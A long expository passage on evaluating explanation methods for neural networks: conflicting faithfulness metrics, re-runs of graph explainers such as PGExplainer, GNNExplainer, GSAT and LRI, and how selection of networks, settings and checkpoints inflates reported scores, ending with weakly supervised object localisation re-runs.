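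Suppose explanation B picks features 2 and 3, and explanation C picks 3 and 4. B's features alone give 0.35, so its sufficiency is $1.00 - 0.35 = 0.65$. C's is $1.00 - 0.30 = 0.70$. Deleting B's features leaves 1 and 4, so its comprehensiveness is $1.00 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Deleting C's leaves 1 and 2, which gives $1.00 - 0.05 = 0.95$. B scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, but C scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

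A third explanation, A, gives each feature a score equal to the drop when that feature alone is removed, and its top two features are 1 and 2. With infidelity computed for single-feature removals, the results are:

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
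| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation ranks first on one of the three criteria, and A has a perfect score on one but ranks last on the other two. These numbers contain no measurement error.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such conflicts: people may have rival concepts of faithfulness, they may measure the same quantity with different errors, or they may fill in one incomplete requirement differently. They favour the third, because all eight criteria share the basic concept of judging an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs, but each defines a different quantity. The requirement is incomplete because an explanation doesn't come with a specific claim to test. If an explanation of a negative review picks out the words "painfully slow", it could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words would have been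 enough to produce it. Which claim to test can be decided only from how the explanation will be used.

Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the main reasons for the rejection. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default but add nothing separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the borrowing figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either listed reason. Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone also fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing only one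 then changes nothing, so both score zero.

The argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. Scores can also disagree because a test measures its target badly, as when the model's probability drops sharply because a photograph full of grey holes looks strange. Both causes probably contribute to the low correlations in the image studies, but none of the three studies separated them.

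### A comparison with scientific labels

Agreement between scores is only indirect evidence about $r$. *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from datasets with explanation labels. It tests 13 methods in geometric deep learning, which applies neural networks to points in space, such as atoms or hits in a particle detector.

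Zhu and colleagues distinguish sensitive patterns, the points that most affect a particular model's prediction, from decisive patterns, the points that determine the correct label regardless of the model. In the first section's example, the water is the sensitive pattern and the duck is the decisive one. To measure how well an explanation finds sensitive patterns, they use a fidelity score that combines fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus over explanations of different sizes. For decisive patterns, they use explanation AUC or, on one dataset, the share of labelled points among the top 20.

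The four datasets are closer to practice than datasets with planted motifs. Two contain particle collisions, with the tracks of muons as labels. The third contains molecules in which two functional groups determine the property, and the fourth contains proteins, with labels marking the site where a drug binds. Zhu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each dataset with ten seeds. They applied eight post-hoc methods to these networks and trained five inherently interpretable models separately.

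They conclude that post-hoc explanations match sensitive patterns well but decisive patterns poorly. As evidence, they scored the labelled points as if they were an explanation. On the molecules, with the Point Transformer network, the labelled groups had a fidelity of 18, on a scale where 0 means no effect, compared with 64 for the best post-hoc method. The network was about 95% accurate, so it may well have relied on something else in the molecules. But the low score may also partly reflect the damage done to the input by reducing a molecule to two functional groups.

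A user choosing a method needs to know whether the method with the highest fidelity also has a high explanation AUC. Calculated from the averages that Zhu and colleagues published for the post-hoc methods, the rank correlation between the two scores averages about 0.72 over the 12 combinations of dataset and network, ranging from slightly below zero to 0.98. The same method ranks first on both scores in five of the 12 combinations.

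In the nine combinations scored by explanation AUC, the average results of three ways of choosing are:

| How the user chooses a post-hoc method | Average explanation AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| By highest fidelity | 0.80 |
| By highest explanation AUC | 0.84 |

Choosing by fidelity therefore captured about three quarters of the possible gain without explanation labels, but much of that gain came from avoiding methods that had failed completely, such as GNNExplainer, with an AUC of 0.26 in one combination. Fidelity was less reliable for choosing among the highest-scoring methods. On one of the particle datasets, Grad-CAM had a fidelity of 0.936 and GNN-LRP, which passes the prediction back through the layers, had 0.934. Choosing by fidelity would have selected Grad-CAM, even though its explanation AUC was 0.69 and GNN-LRP's was 0.86. The published figures are also averages over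 ten networks, so a user with only one network would get noisier fidelity scores.

Fidelity doesn't work for comparing a post-hoc method with an inherently interpretable model, because each score then describes a different network. On the protein data with the EGNN network, integrated gradients had a fidelity of 0.86, and 61% of its top 20 points were labelled. For LRI-Gaussian, which learns how much noise each point can tolerate, the figures were 0.55 and 74%. Choosing by fidelity would therefore have favoured integrated gradients, although LRI-Gaussian found more of the binding site. LRI-Gaussian also had the best explanation AUC in most other combinations of data and network, but only the two LRI methods were designed for this kind of data, and Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the other 11.

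They also tested prediction accuracy as a guide, using 150 networks of widely varying accuracy for each combination of dataset and network type. Explanation AUC rose roughly in line with accuracy, so accuracy can help people avoid badly trained networks, but it may not help at all in choosing among well-trained ones. Across ten EGNN networks on the molecules, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, while PGExplainer's explanation AUC had a standard deviation of 0.22.

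A user can also average the explanations from all ten networks instead of choosing one. Averaging with weights based on fidelity improved the match with the labels by 7 to 13% on average, depending on the dataset. Averaging several runs of an explainer on a single network helped much less, probably because each network has quirks that only averaging across networks can cancel out.

### Two ways to misuse a score

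Researchers who choose a method by its fidelity often report that fidelity as evidence of its quality. Fresh test data correct only the part of the error that comes from reusing the score. The rest remains because the score can depend on something other than quality. By the formula from the second section, if the winner's score is $k$ standard deviations above the mean, its quality is on average only $rk$ standard deviations above the mean. With $r = 0.5$, the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. With $r = 0$, the winner's quality is on average no higher than the mean.

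Testing on new data can't reveal this gap if the score rewards a stable property such as smoothness, since the winning method's maps will be just as smooth on new images. The researcher should also report at least one score that wasn't used to choose the method and has different weaknesses. If the method was chosen by comprehensiveness, a deletion curve adds little, because both scores are computed by deleting the top-ranked features. Results on a model with planted features are better evidence.

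The second misuse is choosing the score after seeing the results. Suppose five methods are equally good and a researcher computes eight unrelated scores. The probability that the researcher's own method comes first on at least one of them is $1 - (4/5)^8$, or 83%. Real scores are correlated, which lowers this figure, but every filling colour, removal order and number of deleted pixels adds another version of a score to choose from. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, a supporter of SHAP could have reported the score that fills deleted pixels with random colours, and a supporter of gradient times input could have reported the one that uses the mean colour, each with a plausible reason.

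Fixing the score in advance prevents this. Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing scores in a pilot study, which is legitimate if the rule for choosing them doesn't depend on which method wins. In their ImageNet example, they ran every score on 64 images, dropped those with $\alpha$ below 0.3 and kept one from each group of highly correlated scores. But $\alpha$ measures only consistency, so a score that always ranked the smoothest map first could have a very high $\alpha$.

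### Several scores, but no average

Tomsett and colleagues advise against relying on one score, and their results for an edge filter support this advice. The filter ranked among the best methods when the least important pixels were removed first but did poorly when the most important were removed first, so a researcher with both results would notice that something was wrong. Comparing scores with different weaknesses can reveal errors in each, provided that the researcher reports them separately.

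Averaging scores hides such conflicts, and the result depends on which scores are included. In the example with explanations A, B and C, B and C tie if the researcher averages their ranks on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Adding infidelity to the average puts B first, but if the researcher instead adds a second deletion score that agrees with comprehensiveness, C comes first. Somebody who needs to know which features are enough for the prediction should choose B in either case.

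Duan and colleagues combine rankings on a larger scale. They count how often each method beats each of the others over 26 combinations of dataset, network and removal order, and convert the results into a single leaderboard. Gradient times input ranks first and integrated gradients second. Duan and colleagues hope that the variety of cases will cancel out the bias from damaged images. Averaging can reduce errors that differ from case to case, but it won't remove an error common to deletion tests, because all 26 cases involve deleting pixels. The leaderboard is also of limited use to someone with one network and one dataset, because the rankings varied so much between cases.

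Averaging makes sense for repeated measurements of the same quantity, such as one score over many images or several random fillings. Once the chemist has decided whether the explanation should identify atoms the prediction depends on or atoms that are enough for it, they can average the matching score over molecules and seeds. The other scores can still rule out an explainer that does no better than random on any of them. If two explainers remain and their matching scores differ by no more than the noise, the label-free evidence doesn't favor either.

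## Graph explainers re-run without choosing the pre-trained model

Luo and colleagues reported an explanation AUC of 92.6 for PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs and 87.3 on Mutag. (Graph papers multiply the AUC by 100, so chance is 50.) Two years later, Miao and colleagues ran PGExplainer on ten independently trained networks and got averages of 84.6 and 60.9. They attributed the difference to the original study's choice of network. Both papers give enough detail to check that explanation.

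### How each method depends on the network

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom if the graph is a molecule. In every layer, each node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers an atom's numbers reflect atoms up to two bonds away. The network then pools all the nodes' numbers and makes its prediction from the result.

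GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both fit their masks to the predictions of a frozen, trained network. PGExplainer also uses the network's atom embeddings as inputs, scoring each bond from the embeddings of the atoms at its two ends. If two networks represent atoms differently, PGExplainer therefore has different inputs as well as a different model to explain.

GSAT instead learns each edge's probability $p$ of being kept together with the predictor. Its penalty for too little randomness is the average over edges of

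$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is a fixed probability, usually 0.7. An edge with $p = 0.7$ costs nothing, one with $p = 1$ costs 0.36, and one with $p = 0$ costs 1.20. An edge that doesn't help the prediction therefore drifts towards 0.7 instead of 0. Unlike the penalties in GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, this one does not favour small explanations. In one example, GSAT correctly highlighted three separate house motifs in the same graph.

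### Reported and re-run scores

Luo and colleagues trained one network per dataset and used it for all the post-hoc explainers. They averaged PGExplainer's results over ten runs, so their standard deviations reflect randomness in the explainer but not in the network. Miao and colleagues used a new network for every run, so their standard deviations reflect both.

The table compares the two sets of scores. The "best of ten" column adds 1.54 standard deviations to the re-run average, following the formula from the second section. The last column shows how many standard deviations the reported score is above the re-run average.

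| Explainer | Dataset | Reported | Re-run | Best of ten | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | BA-2Motifs | 92.6 | 84.59 ± 9.09 | 98.6 | 0.88 |
| PGExplainer | Mutag | 87.3 | 60.91 ± 17.10 | 87.2 | 1.54 |
| GNNExplainer | BA-2Motifs | 74.2 | 67.35 ± 3.29 | 72.4 | 2.08 |
| GNNExplainer | Mutag | 72.7 | 61.98 ± 5.45 | 70.4 | 1.97 |

All four scores fell in the re-run. PGExplainer's lead over GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs shrank only slightly, from 18.4 points to 17.2. On Mutag, its 14.6-point lead became a 1.1-point deficit, which is well within the noise.

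Choosing the pre-trained model could produce a lead of that size on Mutag. If each explainer were judged only on the network where it scored highest out of ten, PGExplainer would lead by about 17 points despite its slightly lower average, because its scores vary three times as much.

That doesn't show that anyone selected the network. Miao and colleagues describe the original network as "selected" and say that they themselves did not "cherry pick", but Luo and colleagues mention no search over networks. The four scores also don't fit a single search. PGExplainer's score on Mutag is about what one would expect from the best of ten networks, but its score on BA-2Motifs is closer to the best of three, and GNNExplainer's two scores would take the best of 25 or more. Both explainers shared a network, so if someone had picked it to make PGExplainer look good, GNNExplainer should have gained less.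 Yet GNNExplainer's reported scores are more standard deviations above its re-run averages than PGExplainer's are.

The reported scores could also be due to luck with a single network. If scores are normally distributed, about 6% of networks would give PGExplainer at least 87.3 on Mutag. Only about 2% would give GNNExplainer its reported score on either dataset, so luck is a less convincing explanation for GNNExplainer's scores.

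The networks also differed. Luo and colleagues used three layers with 20 numbers per node and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Miao and colleagues used a two-layer graph isomorphism network (GIN) with 64 numbers per node and trained for 100 epochs. The two designs reached 87% and about 90% accuracy on Mutag, but an explainer may work better on one than on the other. Separating the effect of network design from the effect of choosing the pre-trained model would require training ten networks of the original design and running both explainers on each.

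The PGExplainer appendix supports the original authors. In an extra experiment, Luo and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters on validation data, and some scores were higher than in the main results. They attribute the increase to the tuning, which suggests that the main results didn't benefit from it. The experiment also confirms that tuning can raise PGExplainer's scores, which matters to a chemist if the tuning used explanation labels.

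### Training past the best explanation

Longer training may also explain some of PGExplainer's drop from 87.3 to 60.9 on Mutag. Luo and colleagues trained it for 30 epochs on every dataset. Miao and colleagues list 100 epochs as the default for Mutag and BA-2Motifs, apparently for explainers as well as networks, and they scored post-hoc explainers after the last epoch. As the first section described, PGExplainer's explanations of Mutag were good in the first five to ten epochs and then became much worse.

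Explanations can get worse while the loss falls because the explainer's loss measures how well the frozen network predicts from the selected fragment. The network learned from whole molecules and may respond to fragments in arbitrary ways. With enough training, the explainer can find fragments that happen to produce the right output on the training molecules, whether or not they contain the NO₂ group. Removal tests have a similar problem with damaged inputs. GNNExplainer had a different problem on BA-2Motifs, where its loss stayed high and its explanations never became good.

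Miao and colleagues suspect that this overfitting is why the original papers recommend so few epochs. A chemist can follow a recommendation to train for 30 epochs without having any explanation labels, but whoever chose that number may have used them. If they chose it by watching explanation AUC on Mutag, the labels would raise scores on Mutag but not on a new dataset. Recommended settings therefore need testing on datasets that their designers didn't use.

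### Who benefits from the re-run's rules

Miao and colleagues designed GSAT, so their own protocol deserves the same scrutiny.

| Choice | What they did | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Best validation predictions for GSAT and other interpretable models; last epoch for post-hoc explainers | GSAT, at least on Mutag |
| GNNExplainer's settings | Best of 12 combinations by validation explanation AUC | GNNExplainer |
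| PGExplainer's and GraphMask's settings | Values recommended in the original papers | Unclear |
| GSAT's settings | $r=0.5$ on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, 0.7 elsewhere; scores for nodes instead of edges on some datasets | GSAT, if explanation scores guided the choice |
| Mutag test set | Mutagenic molecules with NO₂ or NH₂, from the pool also used for training and validation | GNNExplainer, slightly |

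The checkpoint rule needs no explanation labels for either kind of method. But GSAT makes its own predictions, so validation accuracy can identify a good checkpoint, while a post-hoc explainer has only its loss, which is misleading on Mutag. Stopping PGExplainer after the recommended 30 epochs would have been fairer and also needed no labels.

Miao and colleagues gave GNNExplainer an advantage by tuning it with labels that users lack. They acknowledge that post-hoc methods have no clear tuning metric in practice. Even so, GNNExplainer scored only 62 on Mutag, so a chemist without labels might do worse. The recommended settings for PGExplainer could have helped or hurt it, because Luo and colleagues may have chosen them on the same two datasets but for a different network.

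The Mutag split put 80% of the molecules in training and 20% in validation, leaving none for a separate test set. GSAT saw no explanation labels in training, so its high score didn't come from copying them, but the score doesn't measure how well GSAT explains new molecules. GNNExplainer was tuned and tested on some of the same labelled molecules.

GSAT scores higher than PGExplainer on both datasets, using either the re-run or the originally reported PGExplainer results. GSAT averaged 98.7 on BA-2Motifs and 99.6 on Mutag. The protocol mainly affects the size of its lead, which is 14 points on BA-2Motifs and 39 on Mutag against the re-run scores, but 6 and 12 against the reported ones.

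Miao and colleagues also removed parts of GSAT under the same protocol. On a dataset with misleading cues, explanation AUC fell from 79.8 to 66.0 without the penalty and to 59.6 without random edge dropping. The checkpoint rule can't explain those differences, so the method itself evidently contributes to the score.

### Harder datasets and misleading networks

That dataset belongs to Spurious-Motif, a family of artificial datasets in which every graph joins one of three motifs to one of three base structures. The motif determines the class and is the labelled explanation. In the training data, each motif appears with its matching base with probability $b$, so the base also predicts the class. The test data pairs motifs and bases at random. Another dataset, MNIST-75sp, represents images of handwritten digits as graphs of small image regions and labels the regions that belong to the digit.

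Miao and colleagues compared the post-hoc explainers with three inherently interpretable models. IB-subgraph looks for a small, informative part of the graph, and DIR tries to find features whose relation to the class stays the same when the rest of the graph changes. GSAT appears twice, once trained from scratch and once starting from a trained network. These are the results with the GIN network:

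| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.5$ | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.7$ | Spurious-Motif, $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 59.0 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 62.3 ± 3.6 | 58.9 ± 1.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.3 ± 4.3 | 69.5 ± 5.6 | 72.3 ± 9.2 | 72.3 ± 2.9 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 73.1 ± 6.4 | 72.1 ± 5.6 | 73.1 ± 4.9 | 66.7 ± 7.0 |
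| IB-subgraph | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 91.0 ± 6.6 | 51.2 ± 5.1 | 57.3 ± 14.4 | 62.9 ± 15.6 | 47.3 ± 13.4 |
| DIR | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 64.4 ± 28.8 | 32.4 ± 9.4 | 78.2 ± 1.3 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 49.1 ± 3.7 |
| GSAT | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 | 78.5 ± 3.1 | 74.1 ± 5.3 | 72.0 ± 4.4 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 97.4 ± 1.8 | 97.8 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.6 | 85.6 ± 1.9 | 83.6 ± 2.6 |

GSAT trained from scratch clearly outscores its rivals on the first three datasets but not on Spurious-Motif, where DIR beats it at $b=0.7$ and PGExplainer matches it at $b=0.9$. The fine-tuned version wins at all three Spurious-Motif settings. Miao and colleagues also tried both versions with a second type of network, PNA, so GSAT has four scores per dataset and each rival has one. Quoting the best of the four for each dataset would give GSAT more attempts than its rivals.

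Some of the averages are probably not close to the score of any actual run. IB-subgraph takes about 40 hours to train on Spurious-Motif, so Miao and colleagues used only five seeds for it. Its 86.1 ± 28.4 on BA-2Motifs could come from four scores near 99 and one near 35. The best-of-five formula would predict an impossible 119, so anyone considering IB-subgraph needs to see the five separate scores.

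Post-hoc explainers may score low on Spurious-Motif because of the networks they explain. These GIN networks classified only 39 to 40% of test graphs correctly, when guessing would get 33%. They had evidently learned to rely largely on each graph's base rather than the motif that determines its label. A faithful explainer should then highlight the base, which lowers its explanation AUC. A chemist who wants to know what causes a property still has good reason to prefer GSAT, but someone auditing the network can't conclude from these scores that PGExplainer explains it inaccurately.

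The same applies to the large variation between networks. If ten networks really rely on different parts of a molecule, faithful explanations of them should differ too. Miao and colleagues treat this variation as a weakness of post-hoc methods, and for the chemist it still is.

Miao and colleagues offer a theorem in support of GSAT. Suppose a subgraph $G_S^*$ determines the label $Y$ through an invertible function, apart from independent noise. Then for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, $G_S^*$ maximises

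$$I(G_S;Y) - \beta I(G_S;G)$$

where $G$ is the whole graph. This is the objective that GSAT's training loss approximates. The proof rewrites it as

$$(1-\beta)I(Y;G) - (1-\beta)I(G;Y\mid G_S) - \beta I(G;G_S\mid Y)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the choice of subgraph. The other two terms each subtract a nonnegative quantity that is zero for $G_S^*$.

Invertibility is a strong condition, and Mutag doesn't meet it. Either NO₂ or NH₂ can make a molecule mutagenic, so the label isn't enough to determine which group is present, and the proof doesn't apply. Spurious-Motif comes much closer to meeting the condition, with one motif per class, yet GSAT trained from scratch scored only 72 to 78 there. The theorem identifies the best possible subgraph but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

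The results also show how well prediction accuracy works as a criterion for choosing between the two versions of GSAT. With GIN on Spurious-Motif, the version trained from scratch is more accurate at all three values of $b$, but its explanation AUC is 7 to 12 points lower. With PNA, the more accurate version also explains better at all three values. On MNIST-75sp, the more accurate version explains worse for both networks, though the difference is negligible for GIN. Choosing by accuracy therefore gives the better explainer in three of eight cases. These are test accuracies, and a user would have only validation accuracies, which may be even less helpful if the validation graphs contain the misleading bases.

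### A successor that tuned without explanation labels

In *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*, Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022) used a stricter protocol. They tuned every method that has hyperparameters by classification AUC on validation data, because tuning on explanations is "impossible in a real-world setting". The searches were similar in size, with 12 combinations for each version of their own method (LRI), 18 for an adapted GNNExplainer and 9 for an adapted PGExplainer.

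LRI extends GSAT to points in space. LRI-Bernoulli randomly removes points, and LRI-Gaussian randomly moves them. The study introduced the four scientific datasets that Zhu and colleagues later used to compare fidelity with explanation AUC. These are the explanation AUCs over five seeds on two of them, one with muon tracks (ActsTrack) and one with molecules (SynMol):

| Dataset | Network | Adapted GNNExplainer | Adapted PGExplainer | LRI-Gaussian |
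|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | DGCNN | 68.9 ± 4.7 | 88.2 ± 3.2 | 95.5 ± 0.3 |
| ActsTrack | Point Transformer | 76.9 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 2.6 | 93.1 ± 1.5 |
| ActsTrack | EGNN | 50.9 ± 3.9 | 30.8 ± 27.6 | 94.3 ± 0.7 |
| SynMol | DGCNN | 49.7 ± 9.2 | 70.5 ± 39.5 | 99.0 ± 0.4 |
| SynMol | Point Transformer | 25.3 ± 3.5 | 87.2 ± 6.1 | 95.4 ± 1.0 |
| SynMol | EGNN | 59.8 ± 9.1 | 90.0 ± 7.9 | 97.3 ± 0.7 |

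PGExplainer was again good on average in some settings and very unstable in others. With DGCNN on SynMol, its standard deviation was so large that at least one of the five runs must have scored below 30. The DGCNN networks had an average prediction AUC of 99.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so it would have been hard to anticipate the bad run from prediction performance.

A shared criterion doesn't help every method equally. LRI's classification AUC depends on the whole jointly trained model. For a post-hoc explainer, the equivalent is presumably the frozen network's performance on the masked input, which is close to the explainer's training loss, and that loss was a poor guide on Mutag. The rule may therefore put PGExplainer at a disadvantage, but its users have the same problem unless they have a better label-free criterion.

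One of the two LRI versions had the highest explanation AUC in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and network. The exceptions include two of the three networks on the protein data, where LRI-Gaussian's AUC was close to chance, at 50 to 54. On the same data, though, 68 to 73% of LRI-Bernoulli's 20 top-ranked amino acids were labelled, compared with 56 to 61% for the best rival. This percentage matters more than AUC to a biologist who can test only a few amino acids.

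Miao co-wrote the GSAT study, the LRI study and the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. All three studies found that jointly trained models explain better, but this is weaker evidence than the same finding from three unrelated groups would be.

### Good explanations that the model barely uses

In *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) question whether GSAT's predictions depend on its explanations as much as they should. GSAT's edge probabilities define a distribution over subgraphs. Ideally, the model would make a prediction for each possible subgraph and average the results, but there are far too many subgraphs. Existing models instead make one prediction from a "soft" graph in which each edge is weighted by its probability.

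The two procedures give different results whenever the network isn't linear in the edge weights. In a two-layer network, for example, information can travel along an edge and back, so the edge's weight enters the calculation squared. If the model keeps an edge half the time, the squared weight is 1 in half of the subgraphs and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.5, while the soft graph gives $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

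One experiment replaced the learned edge weights with random ones of similar mean and spread and recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved. The probabilities should move a lot if the prediction relies on the explanation. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, where GSAT's explanation AUC is close to 100, its predictions moved only a third to a half as far as those of a version that averages over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. GSAT therefore finds the right edges, but its predictions respond to them less than they could.

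This test has no threshold that separates a faithful model from an unfaithful one. Chen, Bian and colleagues also use the theory behind it to motivate their own model, GMT, which samples subgraphs while learning the edge probabilities and then trains a new classifier on the result. They report improvements of up to 10% over earlier models in both explanation and prediction, across 12 benchmarks.

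*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* finds a more extreme failure in many self-explaining graph networks, which can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their predictions. It also finds that most faithfulness metrics can miss this failure. Joint training alone therefore doesn't guarantee faithful explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned about inherently interpretable models in general.

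Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that jointly trained models also give inconsistent explanations when trained with different seeds. They blame redundant edges, which remain because the models do too little to keep explanations concise. This may well apply to GSAT, whose penalty lets an unhelpful edge remain 70% of the time when $r=0.7$.

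### Spurious-Motif in 2026

The 2022 re-run still influences newer comparisons. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to improve GSAT by feeding its edge scores back into it. After the first round, the method rescores the edges of the weighted graph and multiplies each edge's new score by its old one, so scores can only fall. An optional fine-tuning step trains the model to give similar scores in every round.

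Their explanation AUCs for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, DIR and GSAT with GIN match the 2022 figures to the last digit, so they evidently copied those figures. Their comparison therefore keeps the last-epoch rule used in 2022 for post-hoc explainers and sets averages over four new runs against averages over ten old ones.

| Method, with GIN | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT (2022) | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
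| GSAT with feedback | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSAT with feedback and fine-tuning | 84.4 | 84.0 | 80.1 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned (2022) | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |

The first three rows come from the main comparison by Cai and colleagues, which leaves out the fourth. The feedback method improves on GSAT trained from scratch, but the fine-tuned GSAT of 2022 has a higher average at every value of $b$. Some of these differences are within the noise, so the results don't establish that the feedback method is worse, but whether it looks like an advance depends on which baseline it is compared with.

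The choice of network also matters. Cai and colleagues tried three types, but for their main comparison they fine-tuned only the two whose performance changed noticeably after two rounds of feedback. Results for the third, PNA, appear in a separate experiment on the fine-tuning objective. Compared with the 2022 results for GSAT with PNA, the new method's accuracy is 0.4, 5.4 and 2.4 points higher as $b$ increases, but its explanation AUC is 0.8, 2.9 and 7.5 points lower. A chemist choosing between them by accuracy would pick the new method and probably get worse explanations.

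## Object localisation methods re-run under equal supervision

Computer vision researchers have re-run their field's methods for weakly supervised object localisation on a larger scale. The task is to locate an object in a photograph using a classifier trained only on image labels, such as the species of a bird.

To turn an attribution map into a box, software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold, and draws the tightest box around the largest connected patch. The usual measure of overlap is the area this box shares with the hand-drawn one, divided by the area the two cover together. A box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5.

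Class activation mapping (CAM), from 2016, is the baseline. Its maps tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, so later methods try to make the maps cover more of the object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random squares of the training images. ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring regions during training, which forces the network to use other parts. SPG trains on rough foreground masks made from its own activations, and CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another.

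Published scores suggested steady progress. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the best reported score rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for ADL in 2019. On ImageNet it rose from 43.6% to 48.7%.

### Six methods with thirty settings each

Choe and colleagues re-ran all six methods on three network architectures (VGG, Inception and ResNet) and three datasets (ImageNet, the birds, and 100 classes from OpenImages). They followed their protocol from the second section, trying 30 random hyperparameter settings per method in each of the nine combinations. The shared validation sets had 10 labelled images per class on ImageNet, about 5 on the birds and 25 on OpenImages. The experiment took about 9,000 GPU hours.

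They added two comparisons. One was a "few-shot" model, trained directly on the labelled validation images to mark which pixels belong to the object. The other was a blurry blob in the centre of every image, which requires no learning at all. These are the average scores over the nine combinations, from the original study and from a later journal version:

| Method | Original study, best checkpoint | Journal version, last checkpoint |
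|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| HaS | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| CutMix | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| ADL | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| ACoL | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| SPG | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Few-shot model | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Centred blob | 52.3 | 50.5 |

The columns use somewhat different measures, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In the original study, the largest average gain over CAM was 0.2 points. In the journal version, CAM had the highest average of the six methods.

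Results for single combinations of dataset and network varied much more. On the birds, HaS beat CAM by 5.2 points with VGG but lost to it by 4.4 with Inception, so testing only VGG would have made HaS look like a substantial advance. Picking the best of the six methods separately for each combination raises the average to 65.7, but this selects methods by their test scores. The scores have no error bars, and some of these differences may be noise.

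In the search, the new methods worked better at settings closer to switching them off, which may be partly why the tuned methods ended up so close to CAM. ACoL did better with higher values of its threshold, which runs from 0 (erase everything) to 1 (erase nothing), and HaS and ADL did better when they dropped regions less often.

The methods also differed in how sensitive they were to their settings. With ResNet, scores across the 30 settings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for CAM on OpenImages, but 11.9 for ACoL and 9.8 for ADL on the birds. By the formula from the second section, choosing the best of 30 settings with perfect labels would gain about 3 points over a random setting for CAM, 24 for ACoL and 20 for ADL. The real gains are probably smaller because the scores are skewed. The birds are also hard for every method. On that dataset, 66% of the random settings did worse than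 the centred blob, and 43% of ACoL's training runs failed to converge. Choe and colleagues recommend plain CAM to anyone who has no boxes, since it is the least sensitive to its settings.

### Where the published gains came from

Part of the apparent progress came from differences in the threshold. CAM kept pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, CutMix used 15%, SPG searched for a value, and the ADL paper didn't discuss the threshold.

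An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a duck covers cells 3 to 8 in a row of ten, and a second method does nothing except take the square root of the first method's scores:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Square root | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |

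With a threshold of 0.2, the first map keeps only cells 5 and 6. Its overlap with the duck is 2/6, or 0.33, which counts as wrong. The second map keeps cells 2 to 9, with an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, which counts as correct. Yet both maps rank the cells identically and have the same explanation AUC. With a threshold of 0.1 for the first map and 0.3 for the second, both keep exactly the cells the duck covers.

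Choe and colleagues found that HaS and ACoL spread their scores more widely than CAM, but that the methods' bounding boxes were about equally good when each used its own best threshold. They therefore evaluated every method at its best threshold in the re-run.

The old score also required the classifier to predict the right class. In the journal version, HaS and ACoL improved average classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points, which would raise the old score even if the boxes stayed the same. Earlier papers had also tested on different combinations of network and dataset, so their numbers were rarely comparable.

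Equal conditions can also put a method at a disadvantage. ADL's old-style score on the birds with VGG fell from a reported 52.4 to 39.2 in the re-run, which Choe and colleagues attribute to shorter training. ADL's box accuracy was 75.6, against a reported 75.4, so the shorter training hurt classification but not box accuracy.

### Best checkpoint or last checkpoint

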